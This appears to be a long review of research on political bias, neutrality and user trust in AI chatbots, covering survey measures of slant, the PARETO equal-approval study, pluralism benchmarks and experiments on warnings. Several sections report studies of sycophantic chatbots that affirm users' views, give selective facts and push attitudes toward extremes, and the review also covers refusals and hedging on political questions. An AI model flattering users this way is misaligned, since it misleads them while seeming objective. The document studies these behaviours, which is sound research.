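Hall acknowledges that under his own remedy, a model that veers toward neutrality could reinforce the status quo, which is itself a slant and could alienate some users.

When a question sets an existing policy against a change, defenders of the policy only need to match the case for change, because a reader with no opinion who gets two equally good cases has no reason to act.

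A balanced answer helps the side that opposes change, and which party that is varies by topic. Liberals are more likely to want a higher minimum wage or an end to executions, so balance on those questions helps conservatives. On birthright citizenship and school vouchers, conservatives more often want change, so balance helps liberals. Across 30 topics these advantages may roughly cancel out between the parties, but not for people who want something that neither party supports. An answer that left out their proposal could still score zero for partisan slant, because respondents judged only which way an answer leaned politically.

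Hall discusses a precedent from American broadcasting, the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 until 1987 required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics claimed that stations avoided those issues so that they wouldn't have to give airtime to everyone with an opinion. A chatbot does the equivalent when it refuses to answer. The objection is much stronger against a refusal than against a balanced answer, which at least includes the case for change.

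It also doesn't show what a company should do instead. A model that favored change would take sides wherever people disagree about the change. Hall says "There's no clean solution to this" and advises companies to decide which values are non-negotiable and be neutral about the rest. As an example of getting this wrong, he cites a February 2024 exchange in which a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, but most questions are harder to sort into those two groups.

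Companies could also offer models with different politics, an option Fisher and colleagues include among their approximations of neutrality. No single company would then be dictating values to everyone, and Hall thinks people would feel less coerced. A reformer could choose a model that argues for reform, but she might then never hear the case against it.

### Tests of newer models

The models in both surveys are now old. In 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six newer ones and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. It did not ask the public what it thought of them, so the analysis covers only the text of the answers and follows up the surveys only indirectly.

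OpenAI and Google are in familiar places at opposite ends of the ranking in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came second, at 70 percent left-only, although readers in 2025 had found that company's models close to neutral. Grok 4.3 was at 40 percent.

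The *Post* had told the models to write at a ninth-grade level in no more than 30 words. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a writer on the forum LessWrong reran the test on two of the models and removed these constraints in stages. The last row includes only questions where at least 30 percent of Democrats favor the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favor the right-leaning one. This leaves out fringe questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

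| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the same instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

It is hard to state two cases in 30 words. The instructions also told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the word "essay" may have led them to argue for one side, though the effect was within the margin of error. A test with no political instructions can therefore still make a model look partisan.

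The complaint about fringe questions also applies somewhat to the 2025 survey, because its topics included whether Russia is an ally, and many Republicans would say no. The problem is less serious there because human readers could say they saw nothing partisan in an answer, whereas the *Post* classified any argument on that question as left or right.

GPT-5.5's answers often favored the left even when they presented both sides. When newer AI models graded the answers more strictly, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's showed at least some preference for the left, though only 21.1 percent failed to give right-leaning arguments substantial consideration. For Claude Opus 4.8, 29.5 percent showed such a preference, and all of those answers took the opposing arguments seriously. An answer can include both sides' arguments and still present one side's as better, which gives a reader who disagrees good reason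 to say that it favored the other party.

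## Surveys measuring approval from both sides of an issue

A slant score near zero can mean that an answer satisfied both parties or that it annoyed them equally. Asking people on each side whether they approve of the answer distinguishes the two cases. Stray and colleagues did this in May 2026 with 7,434 Americans and released the results as a public dataset called PARETO.

### Twenty issues and 1,600 answers

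The researchers collected ten questions on each of 20 issues, almost all of them from Reddit. They wanted questions like the ones people really type, so the tone ranges from strongly in favor of a policy to strongly against it. One neutral question is "What are your opinions on gun control?" In another, which they classed as strongly in favor of deportation, the writer asks whether immigration officers can arrest a Spanish-speaking neighbor who slammed a door in the writer's face.

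Five models gave a default answer to every question: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote three more answers to each question, one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it and one balanced. That makes eight answers to each of 200 questions, or 1,600 in all.

GPT-5.4 wrote the balanced answer by condensing the two one-sided arguments it had written and adding a short opening that acknowledged the disagreement and a closing that described the trade-offs. It had to redo the answer if the two arguments took up different numbers of lines on the screen. Each side's case came first for half of the questions on each issue.

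The default answers differed slightly from what a user of these chatbots would see. The researchers asked for 150 words, switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and removed bold type and headings so that people would judge the content and not the layout.

Each participant read answers on four issues. Before each answer, they said which side of the issue they were on, and afterwards they rated seven statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five were about the answer, including "I approve of this AI response", and two were about whether they would trust the AI and use it again. In total, 7,434 people gave 208,152 ratings. Only about 19 people read each answer, so the averages across issues are much more reliable than the score of a single answer.

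Here, "conservative" and "liberal" describe a person's position on one issue, not their party. Most participants were liberal on some issues and conservative on others. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The quotas for liberals and moderates filled within days, and the researchers then raised the pay from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract more conservatives. People who avoid paid surveys or AI may be missing from both sides.

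### How to calculate maximum equal approval

Let $s_A(y)$ be the average approval that answer $y$ gets from one side of an issue, and $s_B(y)$ the average from the other side, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation first discards every answer that some other answer beats, meaning that the other answer scores at least as well with both sides and better with one. The answers that survive make up the Pareto frontier, $P$. Nobody can replace an answer on the frontier with one that pleases one side more unless the other side likes it less. The answer of maximum equal approval, $y^*$, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

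$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} \, |s_A(y) - s_B(y)|$$

Suppose four answers about the death penalty got these scores (the numbers are made up):

| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for executions | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Argues against executions | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Hedged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Both sides approve of the hedged answer equally, but both prefer the balanced one, so the hedged answer is not on the frontier. Each one-sided answer is on the frontier because its own side prefers it to every other answer. Of the three remaining answers, the balanced one has the smallest gap in approval, so it is selected. Without the first step, which removes answers that are not on the frontier, a company could achieve perfect neutrality by writing an answer that both sides dislike equally.

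Stray and colleagues also considered minimizing the ratio between the two scores, or maximizing whichever score is lower. If small changes in wording cause only small changes in approval, all of these rules should lead to the same ideal answer, where the frontier crosses the line of equal approval. Since nobody can test every possible answer, the survey's winner on each issue was the best of eight, and the choice of rule hardly changed which one won.

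The survey changed one detail of the original proposal. Stray had wanted to ask people whether an answer fairly included their perspective, and warned that this is different from asking whether it is the text they want. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", which is closer to the question he wanted to avoid. But the main pattern was the same for all seven statements the researchers used.

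### The scores from each side

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Lean (conservative minus liberal) | Issues on which it was on the frontier | Issues on which it won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | -0.01 | 17 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | -0.28 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | -0.12 | 15 | 3 |
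| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | -0.10 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | -0.07 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | -0.06 | 13 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | -0.01 | 1 | 0 |

The balanced answers' score of 0.68 is an average rating, not the percentage of readers who approved. If the five possible replies are evenly spaced, "neither agree nor disagree" counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75, so the average reaction was a little short of "agree". Answers that argued only for the reader's own side scored slightly higher, at about 0.75.

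That sacrifice is small and about equal for both sides. Stray had once guessed that the best possible answer to a question as bitter as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win approval from only 20 percent of each side. The survey didn't include Gaza, but on each of its 20 issues, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and hate speech reached 0.70.

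Liberals rated the default answers of four of the five models higher than conservatives did, which fits the surveys of perceived slant. Most of this lean must come from what the default answers said, not from conservatives liking AI less and marking everything down, because the two groups gave the balanced answers nearly the same score and their scores for the two one-sided answers were almost mirror images.

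GPT-5.4 allows the cleanest comparison because it wrote both the default and the balanced answers. Its balanced answers scored 0.08 higher than its default answers on the conservative side and 0.03 lower on the liberal side. OpenAI would gain more approval than it lost by switching to balanced answers, at least for short answers like these.

Grok 4.1's default answers leaned as little as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other answer scored at least as well with both sides and better with one. Grok's lean was small on average but varied widely by issue. Liberals rated its answers higher than conservatives did on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, while conservatives rated them higher on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. A user who asks about only one of these topics has good reason to think Grok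 is partisan. The other models' lean also varied by issue, and most default answers on school vouchers and hate speech scored better with conservatives.

Emotionally or politically charged questions lowered approval, especially for default answers. A company that tests its model on neutrally worded questions can therefore overestimate how much users will approve of its answers. A chatbot that does well on "Should abortion be legal?" may do worse on "Why isn't affirmative action racist?", because answering the question as asked accepts its premise and correcting the premise sounds like a lecture.

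Agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" fell by no more than 2 percent on average when a balanced answer replaced one that argued only for the reader's side. On average, people thought an answer that left out their opponents' views entirely was at least as fair as one that included them. A company that asks users whether its answers are fair, without checking which side those users are on, will learn very little about balance.

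### Abortion and police funding

Some groups' approval fell much more than average when an answer was balanced instead of arguing their case. On abortion, approval fell 26 percent on the conservative side. On moving money from the police to social services, it fell 14 percent on the liberal side.

Stray and colleagues conclude that the balanced answers were not biased, since each side got a paragraph, and that these readers disapproved of including the other side at all. That is plausible for abortion, because someone who believes that abortion kills a child may object to a paragraph defending it, however carefully GPT-5.4 words the rest. At least one reader reacted that way to school vouchers, complaining that there are "not two sides".

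However, the structure of the answers doesn't prove it, because one side's paragraph may have contained weaker arguments. A religious opponent of abortion, for example, could find that a paragraph about protecting potential life left out her main reason. Researchers could test this by letting committed people on each side write their own paragraph and seeing whether the loss shrinks.

A large loss can also come as much from liking the one-sided answer a lot as from disliking the balanced one. The researchers treat the loss as a measure of how tempted a person might be to leave a balanced chatbot for one that agrees with her. By that reading, people who want to ban abortion would be the most tempted by a chatbot like Gab's Arya, while most other people would gain little by switching.

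### What readers complained about

Participants also had to write at least 60 characters about what they liked or disliked in each answer. The researchers examined the comments from readers whose seven ratings averaged 0.25 or less, which means strong dislike. They listed 22 common complaints and had an OpenAI model mark which ones each comment contained. The last two rows of this table multiply the shares to show how often a complaint came up among all readings, where a reading is one participant rating one answer.

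| | Default answers | One-sided answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers strongly disliked the answer | 7% | 14% | 4% |
| Of those comments: the answer was one-sided | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Of those comments: false balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Of those comments: confusing or vague | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| One-sidedness, share of all readings | 3.4% | 8.4% | 1.8% |
| False balance, share of all readings | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

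Of the hostile comments on balanced answers, 45 percent alleged one-sidedness, even though every balanced answer gave both sides a paragraph of the same length. The readers who wrote these comments saw an even-handed answer as taking a side, but very few readers left hostile comments on balanced answers at all. If the eight kinds of answer had about equally many readers, balanced answers drew roughly 150 hostile comments, of which fewer than 70 alleged one-sidedness and about 15 alleged false balance.

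False balance made up a larger share of the complaints about balanced answers than of those about default answers, but people disliked balanced answers less often, so complaints of false balance came from the same share of all readings for both. Even that small share may partly reflect labeling errors. The OpenAI model labeled 7 percent of the hostile comments on one-sided answers as complaints of false balance, though those answers made no attempt to present two sides. The model was given only the comments, so its labels couldn't be checked against the answers as it assigned them.

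Apart from such errors, 1.8 percent and 0.4 percent are minimums. Readers strongly liked 42 percent of balanced answers and strongly disliked 4 percent, but nobody counted the complaints in comments on the other 54 percent. If one in thirty of those comments called the answer one-sided, the total would double. Readers can also suspect a slant without mentioning it when asked a general question about what they liked and disliked.

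The survey asked about the suspicion directly in one of its seven statements, "This AI response is biased against my view". The researchers scored it in reverse, so a high number meant little perceived bias. Balanced answers averaged above 0.60 with both sides on this statement, as on the others, so on average readers leaned toward saying that the answer was not biased against them. The researchers published the detailed scores for this statement only as a chart. Even with an average above 0.60, a sizable minority could still have agreed that the answer was biased, and the share who did would measure the hostile media effect better than the comments do.

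The statement has two problems. It also served as an attention check, and responses to it correlated less strongly with responses to the other six statements than those did with each other. Stray and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to the statement's reversed wording, which people often misread. Another possible explanation is that some readers approved of an answer but still thought it was biased against them.

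Among readers who strongly liked a balanced answer, 66 percent praised its balance in their comments, and 40 percent praised it for staying impartial even where it disagreed with them. Only 9 percent praised it for taking a reasoned position, compared with 20 percent for default answers. One participant liked that Grok answered a question on gun control "without trying to sugar-coat it". A balanced answer can disappoint readers like that even if it is fair.

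### Reading about politics and asking about it

None of the eight kinds of answer was a deliberate refusal or a hedge, so Silver and Shaw's findings about silence could still apply to refusals, even though most people accept balanced answers.

Participants also knew only that "an AI" had written each answer. News audiences judge a story partly by its source, so the same balanced answers might not score 0.69 with liberals if they were labeled as Grok's, or 0.68 with conservatives if they were labeled as coming from a company conservatives consider liberal.

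Participants also read answers to questions that other people had asked. Someone reading a stranger's question about deportation can judge the answer from a distance, while the person who asked it may take a balanced reply as a correction. Even so, in 23 percent of the hostile comments on balanced answers, participants complained that the answer ignored the user's perspective, though they were not that user. On the other hand, participants declared their own side just before reading, which may have made them more alert to slights than usual.

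In ordinary use, the answer may also change. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the range of claims people made in real online discussions, and found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user revealed what she believed. A user who argues with a chatbot for ten minutes may get an answer closer to her own side's argument than to the balanced answers in the survey, and she would probably like it better.

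An experiment during the 2024 election comes closer to real use. A team including Joseph Mernyk and Robb Willer of Stanford University built a chatbot that answered voters' questions from the records of Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American elections. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas took part. Those who used the chatbot rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with voters who used whatever source they preferred, chatbot users also became more likely to say they would vote, felt less hostility toward the other party, and chose candidates who better matched their own policy views.

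These people used the chatbot themselves, so the favorable reactions in the PARETO survey probably didn't come entirely from reading other people's questions. But a voter guide's task is easier. Ballotpedia can supply the answer to "What is this candidate's position on taxes?", and the chatbot never has to say whether taxes should go up. The average rating could also hide a difference between the parties. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes a national survey by the same team, which found that many Americans were open to using AI for voting information, but that worries about accuracy and bias persisted. Using a chatbot may calm some of those worries, or the people who are most worried may never try one.

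The Stanford team now plans to compare a similar assistant, VoteMate, with the leading companies' models on accuracy, neutrality and which election questions each will answer. The comparison could begin to fill the gap in evidence on refusals.

### Approval, power and truth

People can approve of false claims, so a false answer that reassured both sides might score higher than an accurate one that upset them both, and it would count as neutral under this measure.

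Stray and colleagues respond that most political controversies are partly about values, and that people on each side will object to misleading claims made for the other. If the paragraph for gun control contained a misleading statistic, supporters of gun rights would approve of the answer less, and it would lose to a more careful one. They point to recent research in which political motives helped crowds of volunteers check facts. They present this as a hypothesis for later work to test.

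The two sides can keep each other honest only if readers recognize misleading arguments. Comments from the survey give some reason to doubt that they do. Of the readers who strongly liked a one-sided answer, 26 percent praised its accuracy, compared with 13 percent of those who strongly liked a balanced one. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.4 to write the one-sided arguments as plain facts, without phrases like "supporters say", and readers seem to have taken the confident tone as a sign of accuracy. The one-sided answers may well have been accurate in what they said, but they left out half the argument. Opponents might still catch an outright falsehood about a subject they know well, but they would be less likely to catch one in a claim that neither side has looked up.

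Repeating a terrible idea could also help it spread. The researchers answer that an idea with enough believers to cause a recognizable controversy has already spread, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to turn against democracy. They make an exception for incitement to imminent violence. Stray argued in an earlier essay that equal approval assumes only that people on both sides have equal dignity, not that their ideas are equally good. A reader can accept that and still not want a chatbot to make the best case for her opponents' views.

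The researchers also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls in their replies on unequal power. He asked which rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in society they would occupy. Someone who didn't know which side of an issue they would be on would have no reason to favor either, and maximizing equal approval also protects the less satisfied side.

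This works as an argument for treating readers equally, but it doesn't answer the objection. Rawls was concerned with people's positions in life, and in a dispute over the death penalty, the condemned prisoner is in the worst position, not the readers who give the answer a lower score. Equal approval addresses the narrower question of how one source of information can keep the trust of people who disagree. The researchers accept that AI should openly take a side for some purposes.

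### When there are more than two sides

Every issue in the PARETO survey had exactly two sides, which the researchers took from opinion polls, so someone who would allow executions only for terrorism had to choose one of them. For future work, they suggest that if an answer has room for $k$ positions and the country has $n$ people, every like-minded group of at least $n/k$ people should have its position included. A group would then need a quarter of the population to be guaranteed a place in an answer with four positions, but half in an answer with two. An answer with only two sides can therefore easily leave out a view that millions of people hold.

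Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much gets left out. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable. They put 60 questions to 1,208 Americans, some about politics and others about religion, work or family, with three questions for each person. Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it on a scale from 1 to 5, and voted on statements that other participants had written. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the people in that group gave it an average of at least 4, which meant "mostly represented". A model's score is the share of viewpoints its answers covered:

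$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{viewpoints covered}}{\text{all viewpoints found}}$$

The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. If an answer represents only the 61 percent of participants who want stricter laws and the 5 percent who want some regulation but also affirm gun rights, it covers two of the six and scores 0.33. If each viewpoint is weighted by the share of participants who hold it, the score doubles to about 0.66. The unweighted score protects small groups, while the weighted score avoids penalizing a model heavily for omitting a view that hardly anyone holds.

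The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the plain version. For about 31 percent of viewpoints, none of the eight models gave an answer that represented them. On the weighted version, a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. So the models often failed to satisfy even the largest group, perhaps because people in a large group agree with each other less closely than their votes suggest.

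These numbers look much worse than the PARETO results, but the comparison depends heavily on where the researchers set the threshold. An average of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 corresponds to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The balanced answers in the PARETO survey scored 0.68 and 0.69, so they would have satisfied neither side under that threshold. The surveys also measured different things, since one asked whether people approved of an answer and the other whether they found their view in it. Still, a reaction just short of "agree" can look like broad consensus or like failure, depending on whether a researcher reports the average or a pass rate.

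Poole-Dayan and colleagues also noticed that models with higher coverage tended to be perceived as more slanted. They suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while representing few people. The correlation was 0.41 across only seven models, so it could easily be due to chance.

A model can also raise its coverage by listing more views, including some that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends also measuring validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support. An answer that listed ten positions on gun control, including all six that participants held, would have perfect coverage but a validity of only 0.6, and its readers would have to read four positions that no participant held. In the 150 words that the PARETO answers had, even the six held positions would get only 25 words each, enough to name a position but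 hardly enough to argue for it.

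## How agreement and warnings change whether a chatbot seems biased

The readers in these surveys mostly judged answers to other people's questions. In ordinary conversations, users often say what they think, and the chatbot agrees or argues back. They may also have heard beforehand that it leans left or right. Either experience can change whether they think it is biased, however balanced its answers are.

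### When agreement looks like neutrality

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on four political topics, in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, most of them about gun control. The researchers instructed an agreeable version to affirm the participant's view and a disagreeable version to question it and raise other perspectives. A third version had no instructions, and a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

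People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They were partly right about the disagreeable chatbots, which were instructed to push against whatever the user believed. But they missed that the agreeable chatbots were just as one-sided. This is closer to the way readers on the favored side of a slanted article tend to overlook the slant than to the hostile media effect, because neither kind of chatbot was balanced.

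A third experiment, with 1,183 participants and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots used facts to support their agreement or disagreement, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes became more extreme, while validation explained why they enjoyed the conversation. The changes in attitude were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. Still, selective facts moved people in a direction they already favored, and people didn't think less of the chatbot for being selective.

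Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found something similar in personal conflicts. In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Across all three experiments, with 2,405 participants, people often described the flattering chatbots as "objective," "fair" or "honest." Yet the flattering answers were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, which a fair account of a quarrel would include.

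In an experiment where 801 people read a prepared reply, flattery also had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective, making them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. But the researchers didn't assign perceived objectivity at random, so some participants may have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them.

These conflicts were personal rather than political. Someone who has quarreled with a friend wants to hear that she behaved well, and she has no partisan reason to distrust the answer. The political experiments by Rathje and colleagues are therefore better evidence about how biased chatbots seem, though both studies support the same conclusion.

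Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Silver and Shaw, by contrast, found that people took silence as a sign of hidden disagreement. Perhaps someone who confesses to a quarrel expects criticism and takes its absence as support, while someone who announces a political opinion expects agreement and notices when it is missing. If so, the same noncommittal wording could seem friendly or hostile depending on which reply the user expected, though nobody seems to have tested this.

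### Ordinary and balanced chatbots

The unprompted chatbot matters most here because it is closest to what people ordinarily use. Rathje and colleagues' abstract compares only the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots on perceived bias. The clearest result for the unprompted chatbot is about attitudes. Iyer reports that GPT-4o without instructions did not make people's views significantly more extreme, contrary to the researchers' prediction. So it didn't affect people the way the agreeable version did, but that doesn't show how biased they thought it was.

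A chatbot isn't necessarily even-handed by default, either. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on three sets of questions in which the user states a view and the model picks between two answers. A model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini matched it 72 to 80 percent of the time. On the question set with the lowest rate, an "objective" version instructed to judge claims on their merits reduced matching from 71.7 to 54.8 percent.

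Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss stronger content moderation, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics, each with one version of the model. On five-point scales, people trusted the objective version less than the default (3.73 against 4.26) and were less satisfied with it (3.76 against 4.41). Two versions told to flatter users scored no better than the default, perhaps because the default was already so agreeable.

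A company that makes its chatbot less deferential could therefore lose some trust, even if the answers become fairer. But the participants rated trust, respect and satisfaction, not bias. The objective version was also told to point out problems in the user's reasoning and hold its position unless she gave it good reason to change, rather than to state each side's case. Since the instructions changed both the chatbot's tone and its willingness to agree, the experiment can't show which change reduced trust.

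The balanced chatbot in the experiment by Song and colleagues, which ran on the much older GPT-3.5, really did answer each message with an argument for the participant's view and one against it. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

| Chatbot | Average trust | Participants who changed their stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Always agreed | 5.17 | 33% |
| Always disagreed | 4.56 | 59% |

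The balanced chatbot scored at least as well on trust as the agreeable one. The trust score partly reflects perceived bias, because one survey item was whether the advice seemed objective, with "no hidden agenda." This result is the most direct evidence that a chatbot can argue both sides in a live conversation without losing trust.

It is also weak evidence, because each group had fewer than 30 people and the topic was whether economic growth helps environmental protection, which few people treat as part of their identity. Participants rated the chatbot only after a further ten-minute discussion with a person who kept disagreeing with them, which could have made the chatbot seem fairer by comparison. People who campaign for or against abortion might trust a balanced chatbot much less than these students did.

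*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) gives a rough idea of how many ordinary users see bias in a chatbot built to help voters compare parties. Most respondents considered its treatment of the parties balanced, but about one in nine thought it portrayed some parties more favorably (9.9 percent said somewhat more and 1.6 percent said much more). None of the users whom the researchers interviewed could recall a specific example of bias. The study didn't compare the chatbot with an unbalanced one, so the figures don't show how much the balance helped.

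### Friendliness and party identity

Agreement affects how competent a chatbot seems, as well as how biased it seems. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), people talked to a model that argued either for or against a position, and rated it as more competent if it shared their opinion. The correlations were modest, at 0.23 for the model in favor and -0.20 for the critical one, so many people must have given high ratings to a model they disagreed with or low ratings to one they agreed with.

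Agreeing with users can also make an already friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lower their trust in it. Sun and Wang (2025) found this in an experiment with 224 people that varied a chatbot's friendliness and its tendency to agree. This may help explain why the flattering versions of GPT-5.4-mini did no better than the default.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to chatbots that belonged to their own political group or the opposing one. The chatbots either agreed or disagreed with them, and most participants correctly reported which. They were less accurate when the chatbot disagreed, particularly if it belonged to their own group. The researchers suspect that its respectful tone made the disagreement less obvious. A courteous chatbot could therefore seem less biased without being more balanced, so users' ratings are a poor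 guide to whether it covers both sides.

### Telling people that the chatbot is against them

A chatbot's reputation can matter before it has said anything. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Over three rounds of conversation, GPT-4.1 tried to persuade them of the economists' view, with instructions to be as persuasive as possible without inventing evidence or deceiving anyone.

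Before the conversation, some participants saw no message and others saw one of three warnings. A general warning said that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. A short partisan warning attributed bias to training data that favored the other party, citing left-leaning sources for Republicans and right-leaning sources for Democrats.

The strongest warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other party, along with facts about him. The facts were true, but Republicans and Democrats each saw only the ones that would bother them. Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Biden's reelection campaign. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

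| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0 to 4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General warning about bias | About 1.17 | About 2%, not significant |
| Partisan warning about training data | 0.93 | 23% |
| Partisan warning with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The regression results in DiGiuseppe and Robison's February preprint imply that a general warning that AI can be biased made almost no difference. A warning that it was biased against the participant's own party made a substantial difference, but GPT-4.1 still kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect under the strongest warning. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 22.1 percent abandoned it completely under that warning, compared with 34.4 percent of those who saw no warning.

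Both partisan warnings also made people more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say so without a warning, but the difference was no longer significant among people who saw one. Most people who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, which suggests that its reputation was still easy to change. But participants rated its bias soon after reading the warning, so some may have repeated what they had read.

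The strongest warning led people to write and argue more, without making them noticeably more dismissive. Because the chatbot replied to what they wrote, the people who argued more also received somewhat different answers. The drop in persuasion therefore includes any effect of the argument itself, as well as people's reluctance to believe a source they distrusted.

This experiment shows that a chatbot's reputation can change how people respond to it even when its instructions stay the same. It doesn't show how they would judge a balanced answer, because GPT-4.1 was openly arguing for one side on questions where economists largely agree, and users who distrust it have a reason to resist that kind of argument. A description of both sides of the death penalty debate would have given them no single conclusion to resist, though suspicious users might still have seen a slant in it, as news audiences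 do with outlets they distrust.

### Warnings about persuasion

A general warning had a different effect in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot argued against most participants' views. One used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing, and the other used Grok 4.5 to discuss one of 15 political topics. Some participants first read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue.

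Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by about 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60), which was only about two points on a 100-point scale. Adding the direction of the chatbot's argument to the warning made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI, whereas the partisan warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment reduced it slightly.

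One general warning worked well and the other barely worked, and the wording may explain why. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning described bias as a flaw that remains despite developers' efforts, whereas Orchinik and Rand's described a chatbot that someone may have instructed to manipulate the user. People may tolerate an imperfect source more readily than one with a motive, much as participants in Silver and Shaw's experiment trusted a retiring judge more than one facing an election. The studies also covered different topics, and nobody has compared the two warnings directly.

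Orchinik and Rand's warning was accurate, because their chatbots had instructions to persuade. A company whose chatbot is meant to be even-handed faces a harder choice, because telling users that AI answers can be selective may help them notice a real slant but could also teach them to suspect a balanced answer. To test this, researchers would need to give the same warning before balanced and one-sided conversations and ask people how biased each one seemed.

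### Refusing and hedging in a live conversation

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a chatbot that refuses or hedges in a live political conversation and then measured how biased they thought it was. Researchers have assigned people to chatbots with political opinions, but often to study persuasion. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment with neutral, liberal and conservative versions of a model. Participants discussed obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which the researchers chose because few people would already have strong views on them. Such subjects would also suit a test of perceived bias, since users with no opinion can't mistake agreement with their own view for neutrality.

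The best evidence on refusals does not involve politics. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 599 people rated a series of prepared answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they recognized the false answers were less accurate. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. People also did not think a chatbot's other answers were more accurate because it sometimes refused.

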